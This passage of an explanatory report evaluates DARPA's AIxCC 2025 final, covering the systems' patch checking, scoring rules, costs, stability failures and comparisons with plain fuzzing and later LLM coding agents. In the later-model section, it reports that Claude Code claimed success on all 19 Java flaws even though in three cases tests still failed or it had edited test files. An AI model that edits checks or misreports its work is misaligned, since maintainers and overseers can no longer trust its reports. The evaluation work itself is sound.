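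The test used 92 planted flaws from the contest, and PatchIsland produced plausible patches for 84 of them. According to the paper's table, Buttercup's patching component fixed 57 and RoboDuck's fixed 16, though one sentence in the text swaps the two. The comparison probably overstates PatchIsland's lead, because the researchers had to separate the rival components from the systems around them, and system errors such as failed builds stopped one rival on 21.7% of the flaws and the other on 8.7%. In the contest itself, RoboDuck had 20 correct patches and Buttercup had 19, so the large gap between them in this test may come more from the setup than from the quality of their patchers.

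In a second experiment, the researchers ran five of the team's patchers five times each on the same flaws and counted a success if any run produced a plausible patch. This experiment is more useful than the first for choosing what to run.

| Patcher | Flaws fixed in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 84 of 92 |
| Prism | 84 of 92 |
| Vincent | 83 of 92 |
| Martian | 76 of 92 |
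| ClaudeLike | 72 of 92 |
| All five together | 87 of 92 |

Running one good patcher five times did almost as well as running all five patchers five times, so a small team could start with one patcher and run it repeatedly. Kim, Han and colleagues report that, for 33 practice flaws that MultiRetrieval fixed, each patch cost $0.08 to $1.14 in LLM fees and took 3 to 31 minutes. The team had refined its patchers after seeing those flaws, so patches for new flaws might cost more.

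Having a variety of patchers helps more when something breaks. During the final, Martian failed on some projects because a code-navigation tool would not start, and MultiRetrieval sometimes hit its usage limit, but other patchers kept working. Simple patchers can also fix flaws that elaborate ones do not. In an internal test on 22 new flaws, MultiRetrieval fixed 20, and the much simpler Aider fixed one of the other two.

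The patchers still depended on a central coordinator. In the final, a broken file link in systemd, a Linux component, stopped the coordinator from starting, and Atlantis produced no patches for three flaws in systemd. Kim, Min and colleagues acknowledge that PatchIsland costs more to run than its rivals, because they designed it for a contest with plentiful LLM credits.

### Checks beyond the first PoV

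The seven systems differed in how thoroughly they checked for bad patches. The table is based on Zhang and colleagues' study of the submitted code.

| System | PoVs run while revising a patch | PoVs run before submission | Project tests | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | One | All | Yes | LLM review |
| Buttercup | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Yes | None |
| RoboDuck | All | All | Yes | None |
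| FuzzingBrain | One | Up to five | Yes | LLM review and brief fuzzing, only for patches without a PoV |
| Artiphishell | Up to 20 per flaw | Up to 20 per flaw | Yes | LLM review and five minutes of fuzzing |
| BugBuster | All | All | No | None |
| Lacrosse | One | One | Yes | None |

Running more PoVs catches patches that block only one way of reaching a flaw. If the LLM repairs the image library's comment reader but not its thumbnail function, a PoV that crashes the thumbnail function will show that the patch is incomplete. Atlantis and FuzzingBrain used one PoV while revising a patch because it was faster, and ran more before submitting it.

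If the system has no PoV for the thumbnail function, a five-minute fuzzing run on the patched program may find one. It may also find a crash that the patch introduced. But five minutes may be too short to find either, and the fuzzer may trigger an unrelated flaw, causing the system to reject a good patch.

Neither check catches the patch that wrongly rejects comments longer than 64 bytes, because nothing crashes. An LLM reviewing the patch might detect the problem if its training covered the format or if it finds the limit elsewhere in the code. Reviews can also catch patches that hide an error instead of fixing it. Kim, Min and colleagues found one such patch among Atlantis's submissions. A function that read JSON, a common data format, still failed on the bad input, but the patch caught the error and returned an empty result.

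Atlantis used LLM review but still submitted this patch. The review took place inside individual patchers, such as Prism, and the central program did not use an LLM to choose among finished patches. Instead, it recompiled the target program with each patch and reran the PoVs. It also checked that the patch changed only source code and left the harness alone, because changing the harness can stop a crash without repairing the target program.

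More checking seems to help, but seven systems are too few to show which checks matter. The more accurate systems tended to use several PoVs, fuzz the patched program or have an LLM reflect on its work. RoboDuck tested its patches against every PoV it had and was still among the least accurate.

Patch checks can also fail to run. After the final, Sheng and colleagues discovered that a missing parameter in one function call had made FuzzingBrain's patching processes crash without reporting an error, so the system submitted many patches without testing them against the known PoVs. A good first test of any of these systems is to give it a patch known to be bad and make sure it gets rejected.

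### Choosing the fewest patches

One correct patch can stop hundreds of crashes, so a system that submitted a patch for every PoV would send the maintainer many duplicates. To avoid this, Atlantis runs each new PoV on the programs it has already patched. If one of those patches stops the crash, Atlantis treats the PoV as a duplicate and doesn't write another patch. After writing a new patch, it also tests the patch against the PoVs still in the queue. During the final, 117 PoVs reached Atlantis's patching component. The first round of checks reduced them to 47, and a check after patching removed two more.

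Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster also looked for the smallest set of patches that stops every known crash. Suppose the system has written three patches for the image library, which has four PoVs. PoVs 1 and 2 crash the comment reader, and PoVs 3 and 4 crash the thumbnail function.

| Patch | PoV 1 | PoV 2 | PoV 3 | PoV 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks the length in the comment reader | Stops | Stops | Crashes | Crashes |
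| B: blocks one kind of thumbnail | Crashes | Crashes | Stops | Crashes |
| C: checks the length in the thumbnail function | Crashes | Crashes | Stops | Stops |

No single patch stops all four crashes. A and B together miss PoV 4, and B and C miss PoVs 1 and 2. A and C together stop all four, so the system can discard B. If it had submitted B before PoV 4 turned up, the maintainer would have a patch that C makes unnecessary.

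The teams handled this risk differently. Atlantis and Buttercup updated their patch sets after each new PoV and submitted immediately. BugBuster updated its set every hour. Artiphishell waited at least 60 minutes before submitting, which gave it time to find a better combination. The contest rewarded speed, but a maintainer would probably rather wait an hour than review an extra patch.

Choosing the fewest patches can also favor a bad one. Suppose patch D makes the library refuse any file with a comment longer than 64 bytes. D stops all four crashes and passes the tests, so the smallest set is D alone, even though it blocks valid scans that A and C allow. D would also make later PoVs that depend on long comments look like duplicates, even if they exposed a different flaw.

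Sometimes one patch repairs several flaws. In shadowsocks-libev, the code that reads JSON checked only that three bytes remained before looking for "true", so it could read one byte past the end of the data. It made the same mistake with "false" and "null". Atlantis had a PoV only for "true", but its patch corrected all three. The organizers had planted these as separate flaws, though a maintainer might reasonably consider them one repeated mistake.

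### Patches without a PoV

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also wrote patches for suspected flaws that they had failed to trigger. Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to reach with an input, and the contest could still give credit for repairing them.

FuzzingBrain tried to write a patch without a proof of vulnerability (PoV) only if it still had none after half the time had passed. In a delta scan, it gave the LLM every function that the change had touched. In a full scan, it had an LLM score the reachable functions and kept up to five that scored at least 7 out of 10. It then told the LLM that the flaw was in one or more of these functions and asked for a patch.

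To limit the risk, all three teams waited before submitting these patches. RoboDuck held them for at least 45 minutes and considered how well its PoV-based patches had done. Lacrosse submitted them 30 minutes before the deadline. FuzzingBrain allowed at most three per task. It also fuzzed the patched program, for 60 seconds according to Sheng and colleagues or 25 seconds according to Zhang and colleagues.

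That fuzzing run is weak evidence that the patch worked. Hours of searching had failed to crash the original program, so another minute would probably pass without a crash even if the patch did nothing. The run is better at catching patches that break the program outright.

Because FuzzingBrain assumes the code has a flaw, it could also patch code that was never broken. A maintainer who receives such a patch must check both whether the flaw exists and whether the change is safe, without a crashing input to help with either.

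## What the 2025 final measured

In the final, all seven systems worked on the same flaws at the same time and under the same limits, and the organizers knew where most of the flaws were. Tests of security tools are rarely so well controlled. But the final ran only once, and a crash in a team's own system could lower its score more than a weak method could.

### Six days without human help

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the scored round was due to open on June 26, 2025, after three unscored practice rounds. When it opened, the organizers cut off each team's access to the cloud account that ran its system. The round lasted 142.7 hours, almost six days, during which nobody could restart a crashed program or correct a setting. The systems could reach commercial LLMs and the files they needed to build the programs under test, but almost nothing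 else on the internet.

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs, on top of what it had received for development. The two budgets together came to about $2,800 per scored challenge. If a system exceeded either budget, its later submissions would not count. Staying far below the budget earned nothing, as Theori points out, so teams had little reason to economize. Even so, no team used up either budget.

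Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24 projects. Sixteen were full scans and 32 were delta scans. They arrived in seven batches, and a system could have up to eight challenges to work on at once. DARPA's totals of 53 challenges and 28 projects include the five challenges without a harness.

The organizers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They covered 34 types, ranging from memory errors to command injection, in which an attacker tricks a program into running commands of their choice. The flaws were unevenly spread, with 12 in Wireshark, nine in PDFBox and seven in POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. A system that broke down on one of these projects could lose a large share of the available points.

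Seven of the projects had no planted flaws, so only real flaws could earn points there. They included all three specifically medical programs: dcm4che and Dicoogle, which handle medical images, and healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts health records. The results on planted flaws therefore come entirely from general-purpose software, although hospitals use much of it too.

### How the organizers scored submissions

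The organizers based the points on how much of a developer's time each kind of submission would save.

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| PoV | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Verdict on a static analyzer's report | 1 |
| Bundle | 7 |

A bundle is a statement that several submissions concern the same flaw. A correct bundle earned half the combined points of its PoV and patch, plus up to three more if it included one of the analyzer reports the organizers had sent out. An incorrect bundle lost points.

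PoVs, patches and verdicts lost value over time. The scoring system multiplied their points by

0.5 + 0.5 × (time left ÷ time allowed),

so a submission at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one. For a verdict, the clock started when the report arrived.

To score, a patch had to build, pass the project's tests and stop every known PoV for at least one flaw, including PoVs from rival teams and the organizers. The organizers could add tests that the systems had never seen. The rules provided for human review and barred patches that merely hid the problem. For example, a patch that deletes every instruction to release memory will stop a program from releasing the same memory twice, but the program will then use more and more memory as it runs.

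Finally, the scoring system multiplied the points for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. PoVs that didn't reproduce a crash, patches that didn't build or fixed nothing, surplus patches, wrong verdicts and wrong bundles counted as inaccurate. Duplicate PoVs counted as neither. Patches that built but failed the project's tests also counted as neither, because developers often revise a change after a failed test.

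### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a delta scan covers a change that introduced the comment overflow into the invented image library, and a system has six hours to work on it. The system submits a PoV after an hour and a half. At two hours, it submits a patch that doesn't compile, and the organizers send an analyzer report that correctly describes the overflow. The system submits a working patch at three hours and confirms the report at four, then bundles the report with the PoV and the working patch.

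| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 × 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Patch that doesn't compile | None | 0 |
| Working patch | 6 × 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Verdict on the report | 1 × 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bundle | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 | 6.125 |
| Total before the multiplier | | 13.125 |

Four of the five submissions were accurate, so *r* is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 0.9984. The final score is 13.10 out of a possible 16, and the broken patch lowered it by about 0.02 points.

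The multiplier stays lenient even when a system submits many broken patches. If the system had sent 12 broken patches instead of one, *r* would be 0.25 and the multiplier about 0.68. The system would still earn 9 points, but a volunteer who had to open 13 patches to find the good one might well stop using the tool.

Bundles also make patches worth more points than the first table shows. A system that writes a patch from a PoV can already match the two, so a correct patch earns bundle points with almost no extra work. In the final, 91 of 99 bundles were correct, and seven of the eight failures came from bad patches rather than wrong matches. Patches and bundles together supplied 78% of the winner's points.

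### What the systems found and patched

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. DARPA reports that teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, compared with two hours in the semifinal.

DARPA's announcement misleadingly describes the repair rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the systems found.

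DARPA also corrected the total number of planted flaws from 70 to 63 after a review. This raised the percentages found and patched, although the number of flaws the systems had found and patched did not change. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives the rates based on the original total, 77% found and 61% patched.

Like the semifinal rates, the combined total flatters the individual systems. This table gives each system's own results, based on Zhang and colleagues' data.

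| System | Final score | PoVs that scored | Patches that scored | Share of points lost to the multiplier | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 0.1% | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 0.3% | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 7.2% | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 8.1% | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0.1% | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 0.3% | $39,800 |
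| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 10.7% | $7,800 |

Only one PoV per flaw could score, so Atlantis proved 43 different flaws. Some of these may have been real flaws rather than planted ones, since both earned points, so Atlantis found at most 68% of the planted flaws and Buttercup at most 44%. Someone who downloads a single system can expect results closer to these figures than to 86%.

The systems differed much more in repair than in discovery. Excluding Lacrosse, they earned from 47.8 to 79.6 points for PoVs and from 14.2 to 171 for patches. BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis but finished sixth because only three of its patches scored.

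Atlantis did not lead in everything. RoboDuck earned more points for Java PoVs, and BugBuster earned the most for judging analyzer reports.

The 45-minute average leaves out every flaw that no system patched. It also covers only writing a patch, while the 491 days that health care takes to patch a flaw include installing the patch on hospital machines. Most of that delay could remain even if writing a patch took no time.

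Together, the teams found 37% of the flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the 2025 final. Some of this rise surely came from technical progress. The final also had far fewer teams, which should have made a high combined total harder to reach. But the flaws were different, the budgets were much larger, and practice rounds gave teams a chance to fix their systems first. Nobody ran the 2024 systems on the 2025 flaws, so it isn't possible to separate these effects.

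### What the $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the contest's program manager, Carney, defined the figure as the cost per "task success", which could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle. The invented submission above therefore contains four successes, all for one flaw. Infosecurity Magazine used the heading "$152 Per Fix", but the figure also covers successes that were not fixes.

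Even with this definition, the figure is hard to reproduce. Carney gives total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 for LLMs. At $152 each, the full $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. The submission statistics in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 correct submissions: 203 PoVs, 99 patches, 38 verdicts and 91 bundles. Dividing total spending by 430 gives about $830 each.

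Duplicates may explain the difference. If DARPA counted each of Lacrosse's 1,200 or more PoVs for one flaw as a success, the average would fall sharply. DARPA may instead have divided only part of the spending. The LLM fees alone come to about $190 per correct submission, much closer to $152.

For a defender, the cost of each distinct flaw is more useful:

| What the $359,000 is divided by | Cost of each |
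|---|---|
| 54 planted flaws found | About $6,600 |
| 43 planted flaws patched | About $8,300 |

Both figures divide the same money in different ways, so they shouldn't be added together. Counting the real flaws found during the final would lower both somewhat.

A defender who ran only one system would pay less, because the $359,000 covers seven systems searching the same code. RoboDuck spent about $1,600 per scoring patch, Buttercup $2,100 and Atlantis $3,300. The cost per point was $151 for RoboDuck, $181 for Buttercup and $263 for Atlantis. Trail of Bits (2025), which also compares cost per point, describes Buttercup's figure as remarkably efficient.

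All these figures depend on how many flaws there were to find, and the final had 63 planted flaws in 48 challenges. A maintainer has to pay for a search even if it finds nothing. RoboDuck cost about $660 per scored challenge and Atlantis about $2,150. RoboDuck would probably have cost more if it had been working properly, since it earned few points in the later batches and may have been doing little work.

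Cloud computing accounted for 77% of the total, so a small project that only switched to a cheaper LLM would save less than it might expect. These sums exclude pay for the engineers who built the systems and for the staff a defender would need to run one.

### Full disks, crashes and a $1.5 million penalty

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Buttercup and RoboDuck kept up well at first, but Buttercup's score leveled off after the third batch and RoboDuck's after the fourth. Atlantis scored in all seven batches and built most of its lead in the later ones.

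The likely trigger was Wireshark, in the third batch. It has 47 harnesses, each about 21 gigabytes once compiled, so together they needed about a terabyte of disk space. That was enough to crash a system that didn't manage its disks carefully. RoboDuck may have worsened the problem by failing to clean up after earlier challenges, since its logs show LLM activity on first-batch challenges while the third batch was running. These explanations are hypotheses, because the teams chose which logs to send and the records are incomplete.

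Other failures had clearer causes. The central machine that assigned Lacrosse's work ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of an error in its submission code. Shellphish reported several faults in Artiphishell, including a wrongly configured LLM budget, and the system spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available for LLMs. Even the winner failed silently on every POI challenge, which left it unable to find seven planted flaws.

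One line of code in Atlantis made it skip files with "fuzz" in their path, to keep it from patching harnesses. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that the organizers' test projects had "ossfuzz" in their names, so the system might not have patched anything. The team fixed the line in time. It later worked out that the names in the scored round would not have triggered the error, but it could not have known this beforehand.

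Scale had already been a problem in the practice rounds. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Buttercup was the best system in the first round, finding and patching a flaw in both challenges for about $1,000. It "crashed hard" in the second round, which had 15 challenges.

Some of these failures matter less outside the contest, because a maintainer who checks one project at a time would put less strain on a system and could restart it after a crash. But the teams had months to prepare and still missed basic faults in their own systems, and a volunteer would have to diagnose such faults in someone else's code.

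Teams that spent more on LLMs generally scored higher, with only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain out of order. But a system that stops working also stops running up LLM charges, so part of this pattern may reflect which systems kept running.

Accuracy decided second place. Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori's RoboDuck had about 227 points and Trail of Bits' Buttercup had 220. The multiplier reduced RoboDuck's score by 16.3 points and Buttercup's by only 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and won $1.5 million less in prize money.

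The cause was RoboDuck's patching. Only 20 of the 63 patches that counted toward its accuracy scored. RoboDuck started work on the patch and the PoV at the same time, which was faster but cost more. Zhang and colleagues found that the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the system wrote many in parallel without adequately checking for duplicates. FuzzingBrain had a similar problem, and only 14 of its 60 patches scored.

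Team Atlanta applied the formula to Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4% and estimated its multiplier at 0.9044, a loss of almost 10%. The actual loss was 7.2%, because the rules applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so a burst of bad patches reduced the points only for the challenge where it occurred.

A 7% loss is also small, given that a maintainer would have had to read and reject 43 patches. Accuracy deserves more weight in choosing a system for a volunteer project than the contest gave it. By that standard, Artiphishell looks better than its fifth place suggests, because all 11 patches it submitted for scoring were accepted, though 11 is a small number.

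### Limits of the contest's design

Each planted flaw had to be one that an input could trigger through a harness, which real flaws don't have to be. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer calls the flaws planted in that project "rather straight forward" and suggests making them harder in future contests, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. Every system failed on two of the six flaws planted in curl, which shows how much easier a flaw can look to someone who has been shown it. A single ordinary technique solved about half of the contest's planted flaws in later laboratory runs, so overall they do not seem to have been exceptionally hard.

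The delta scans were also unrealistic because they included no small code changes without a planted flaw. Twenty-four of the 32 changes had one, and the other eight were all much larger, ranging from 3,200 lines to more than a million. The final therefore provides little evidence of how much time and money the systems would waste on small changes without a planted flaw.

The organizers supplied the harnesses, which specialists often have to write. They also packaged projects that OSS-Fuzz didn't yet cover. A hospital supplier with its own unpackaged software would have to do that packaging before using these systems.

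The budgets were large enough that money seldom limited the search. Atlantis planned to use about 1,500 processor cores for each full scan and 3,000 for each delta scan, according to Kim and colleagues. The final had no low-budget category, so it did not measure how many flaws a system would find on one ordinary machine. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding such a category to future contests, along with one for open-weight models, which were hardly used in this one.

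Each system also had only one scored run. LLMs and fuzzers both involve chance, so a second run might have avoided a crash or caused a new one. The gap between Buttercup and RoboDuck was small enough that their order could easily have changed. Atlantis had a far larger lead, but much of it came while its rivals were failing, which weakens it as evidence that Atlantis had better methods.

No leading AI company entered a system, and the organizers did not run a simple reference system alongside the seven finalists, so the scores only rank the public systems against one another. The organizers accepted or rejected each patch, but the contest did not require any maintainer to merge it or any hospital to install it.

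## What ordinary tools solve on the same flaws

Zhang and colleagues later supplied part of the comparison that the final lacked by running three ordinary tools on the same 63 planted flaws.

### Three tools under ideal conditions

To find flaws, they used parallel fuzzing without an LLM. In parallel fuzzing, many copies of a fuzzer run on one harness and share useful inputs. Each harness got 16 processor cores for up to six hours.

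Two LLM agents attempted the repairs. MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's eight patchers, is a short loop that searches the code, writes a patch and tests it. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both agents received a working PoV and a sanitizer report for every flaw and could write up to three patches per run. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024, so the model could not have memorized the contest.

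The researchers ran each tool three times and counted a flaw as solved if any run solved it. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks, and the table counts only those they judged correct. For example, MultiRetrieval had patches that passed the checks for 57 flaws, and the experts rejected 26 of them.

| Tool | Task | Flaws solved, of 63 | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
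| Parallel fuzzing | Find | 34 | 8,906 core-hours |
| MultiRetrieval | Repair | 31 | $221.69 in LLM fees |
| Claude Code | Repair | 33 | $119.53 in LLM fees |

At an assumed cloud price of 5 cents per core-hour, the fuzzing cost about $445, or $13 per flaw found. The LLM fees came to about $7 per correct patch for MultiRetrieval and under $4 for Claude Code. But checking each agent's patches by hand took a person-week, which would normally cost far more than the LLM fees.

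These prices also exclude much of the work of a real search, because the researchers fuzzed only the harnesses that led to planted flaws. The final's projects had 301 harnesses. Fuzzing each one for six hours on 16 cores would take 28,896 core-hours, nearly ten times as much as an average laboratory run. A project with one harness would need 96 core-hours, or about $5 at the same price.

### What the finalists added

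Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect input with a strict structure, such as valid XML, and OSS-Fuzz's default seeds for them are poorer. Many of the Java flaws also make the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

The C result makes fuzzing look better than it would on a more typical set of flaws. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd contained 21 of the 40 C flaws. The organizers made most of those 21 easy to trigger because, according to their notes, they meant these projects to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

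Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Together these make up the 22 flaws mentioned earlier, eight in C and 14 in Java, most of them found in delta scans. In two curl flaws, the program reaches the faulty code through a function pointer, a stored address that determines which function runs next. This hides the path from someone reading the code, but some systems still found it. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain added little except LLM components to basic fuzzing, and all three found flaws that fuzzing alone did not, which is further evidence that LLMs were responsible for the additional finds.

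These 22 flaws may be the best guide to what a new system could offer a project that OSS-Fuzz already covers. Real flaws in such a project may have survived years of fuzzing, unlike planted flaws, which are new to every tool. So another six hours of fuzzing would probably add little, and an LLM might add more. For software that nobody has fuzzed, plain fuzzing is a cheap place to start.

### Solvable flaws that the finalists missed

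The study's counts imply that fuzzing found two flaws that every finalist missed. Individual systems missed many more, often because of a small mismatch between the system and the project.

The image library libavif uses a testing framework that starts its own fuzzer, which broke some systems' setup. PDFBox's own copy of Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, replaced the copy the systems had installed.

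In the video decoder dav1d, a calculation produces a number too large for its type. The sanitizer that most fuzzing setups use checks memory and doesn't detect this error, so the system also has to run one that checks arithmetic. Several teams included one, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

One systemd flaw crashed the program only when the same input ran a second time. The organizers ran each proof of vulnerability (PoV) 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, saw no crash and discarded a valid PoV. Several systems also lost flaws in shadowsocks-libev because they merged duplicates too loosely.

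Someone had to know the project and the tools well enough to notice that a search was failing silently. A better model would not automatically have prevented these failures. No team had tried using LLMs for this work, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they might take over some of it.

The laboratory agents also repaired nine flaws that no finalist repaired. The finalists' patchers were often just as capable, but some never received a PoV to work from, some were given too many flaws to handle at once, and some belonged to a system that had stopped working.

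Conversely, the finalists repaired 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could. The agents did best on textbook mistakes, such as a missing length check, where the crash report leads almost directly to the fix. A few planted backdoors contained the word "flag", and the patch only had to delete the backdoor.

The web server library Mongoose was harder. Its developers combine many source files into one large file before compiling it, but the sanitizer's report names the original files. The laboratory agents patched the original files and left the combined file unchanged, a mistake that some finalists avoided.

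### Flaws that defeated everyone

Fuzzing and the finalists all missed seven of the planted flaws. Two of these were the curl flaws described earlier, which involve several encryption or scrambling steps. One uses bit-by-bit operations, and the other combines AES, a standard encryption method, with a text encoding called Base64. Checking each step with an ordinary program might stop small LLM errors from adding up.

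The others appear to be in PDFBox, where a single harness leads to four hangs and two flaws that exhaust the computer's memory. A human tester could temporarily patch the easy hang that kept stopping the fuzzers and then continue, but no system tried this.

Eleven flaws received no correct patch from either the finalists or the laboratory agents. Seven were in Java, including four infinite loops and a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that can take extremely long to run. Some patterns allow so many ways to divide the same text that a simple matching program can get stuck trying them all.

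For example, the pattern (a+)+b matches one or more groups of the letter "a" followed by a "b". If the text is 30 letters "a" with no "b", there are 2²⁹ (about 537 million) ways to divide it into groups, and each extra letter doubles the number. To repair such a pattern, the LLM has to work out the worst input and write a pattern that still matches all the text the original should match. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM agents could not do this reliably and suggest giving them a conventional tool for analyzing regular expressions.

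The infinite loops were hard for a different reason: as noted earlier, a hang gives a patcher little information about where it began.

### Would ordinary tools have placed in the top three?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system running these ordinary techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. They do not publish a simulated score, but the contest's results allow a rough check of that claim.

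| Source of points | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 34 PoVs at about 1.7 points each | 58 |
| 18 correct patches at about 5.3 points each | 95 |
| 18 bundles at about 3.5 points each | 63 |
| Total | 216 |

RoboDuck came third with 210.7 points. To match that score, the ordinary system would have needed to correctly patch about 18 of the 34 flaws it found, or 53%. Claude Code repaired 52% of all 63 flaws, so third place is plausible, but only just. The laboratory result had the advantage of combining three runs, while the contest allowed one, but longer fuzzing or better seeds might have found more flaws.

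The result also depends on the rivals' breakdowns. RoboDuck earned few points after the fourth batch, and third place would have required a higher score if every system had kept working. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the finalists were unreliable than that their new methods added little.

The researchers include contest organizers and members of Team Atlanta, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, and their funding came from ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta, so they were not independent of the contest. Both MultiRetrieval and the fuzzing setup came from Atlantis, so the winning team had already prepared these "ordinary" tools for this kind of project. Still, the researchers' main conclusion hardly favors the winner, since they attribute much of the gap in scores to stability.

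A small team also can't use the study to decide which components to leave out, because nobody has removed them from the systems one at a time to see which were worth including.

### Easy to download, hard to keep running

A weaker defender can get the ordinary tools fairly easily. OpenSSF has a public registry with ready-made components for Jazzer, MultiRetrieval, Claude Code and libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer for C programs. Keeping such tools working together is harder, even for specialists.

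BugBuster's team had about 15 full-time members and prioritized stability over new ideas. Still, lkmidas recalls that the team's main fuzzers stopped partway through a practice round because the seed collection had grown too large to compress and unpack. One code change used a newer version of C that the team's analysis tool could not compile. When the organizers changed their software, the team often needed a day or two to fix its own.

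Testing was difficult too. The team collected more than 200 real flaws to practice on, but only about 80 were usable. The testers usually restarted the system after each new feature, so it rarely ran for long. They often couldn't tell whether a component was badly configured or just finding nothing.

FuzzingBrain had a similar problem in its second practice round. According to o2lab, the research group behind it, strategies running in parallel interfered with one another, and failed PoVs overwrote successful ones.

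A maintainer has a much easier task than the finalists did. The system has to work on only one project, and the maintainer already knows how to build that project and how it normally behaves. A hospital or small country that wants to check hundreds of unfamiliar programs has a task closer to the finalists', but doesn't have 15 engineers to prepare for it.

### Stronger models since 2025

Newer models have improved the repair results considerably. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (February 2026) tested ten combinations of models and coding agents on the same 63 flaws, with default settings and no special instructions. The best combinations repaired about 45 flaws correctly and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. The comparison may understate the progress, because the new combinations had only one run each, with up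 to three attempts per flaw, while the earlier figure combines three runs.

However, some of the gain could come from training data. A public website had published partial details of the contest's flaws by October 2025, as curl's maintainer noted in *AIxCC curl details*.

The choice of model mattered more than the agent software around it. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 clearly improved results, while changing the agent software usually made a difference of only a few patches. This helps small teams, which can switch models far more easily than build a new patching system.

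General agents can also outperform specialized ones. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* compared them on 19 of the contest's Java flaws. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, repaired 16, and the best specialized designs repaired 13. These counts rely on automatic tests, and a difference of three flaws could be luck. Claude Code also used between 103,000 and 367,000 tokens (word fragments) per successful repair, far more than the 4,000 to 72,000 that a specialized agent using GPT-5 needed.

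Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. In three cases, the program still failed its tests or the agent had edited the test files, so a maintainer should rerun the original tests instead of trusting the agent's report.

Specialized design may still help when the crash report doesn't show where the mistake is. *Prism* (2026) tested one of Atlantis's patchers on 92 contest flaws. The patcher repaired 77 (84%), at least 27 percentage points more than the tools it was compared with. For 21 of the 92 flaws, the code that needed changing did not appear in the chain of function calls, and the patcher repaired 13 of those.

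Success on the contest's flaws may not carry over to harder tests. *SecProbe* (2026) gave coding agents 353 tasks that required them to identify and repair a flaw. The best-performing model, GLM-5.3, passed completely in 28.33% of runs. Agents often made partial progress, with average scores between 51 and 76, but a partly repaired flaw may still leave software open to attack.

Discovery has advanced too. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) tested a rebuilt version of a finalist's system on the final's 40 C flaws. The system found nine of the 12 flaws that most teams had missed, and the test cost $1,785.60, or about $45 per flaw tested. Successful searches took an average of 12 minutes for a code change and 18 minutes for a full codebase. But the researchers gave the system the right harness and sanitizer for each flaw, which removed two problems that finalists had struggled with in the contest.

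## How many AI-written patches are correct

In some large tests, the best AI agents of 2026 can write patches that stop the known crash for more than 90% of the flaws. Proper checks show that roughly a fifth to two fifths of those patches are wrong.

Studies report both the percentage of flaws a tool repairs and the percentage of its finished-looking patches that are wrong. The first shows how much work the tool gets done, and the second shows how far a maintainer can trust a patch. A tool can lower the second by submitting nothing when in doubt, but this also lowers the first. The second matters more to a defender who has no expert to check patches.

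### Hand reviews of patches for the contest's flaws

In the laboratory tests described earlier, the experts working with Zhang and colleagues found MultiRetrieval's plausible patches semantically incorrect for 26 of 57 flaws (46%) and Claude Code's for 20 of 53 (38%). A flaw counted as correctly patched if any of three runs produced a correct patch, so a maintainer who accepted the first plausible patch would probably have ended up with an incorrect one more often.

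According to the same study, the more careful finalists got 16–21% of their patches wrong (six of Atlantis's 37 and five of Buttercup's 24). These figures come from the contest's accuracy scores, which also penalized patches that didn't build or fixed nothing. The finalists mostly repaired flaws they had found themselves, which may have been easier to fix. So although the figures suggest that careful checking helps, they aren't directly comparable with the experts' review.

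Team Atlanta applied the same standard in its 2026 test of newer models on these flaws. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

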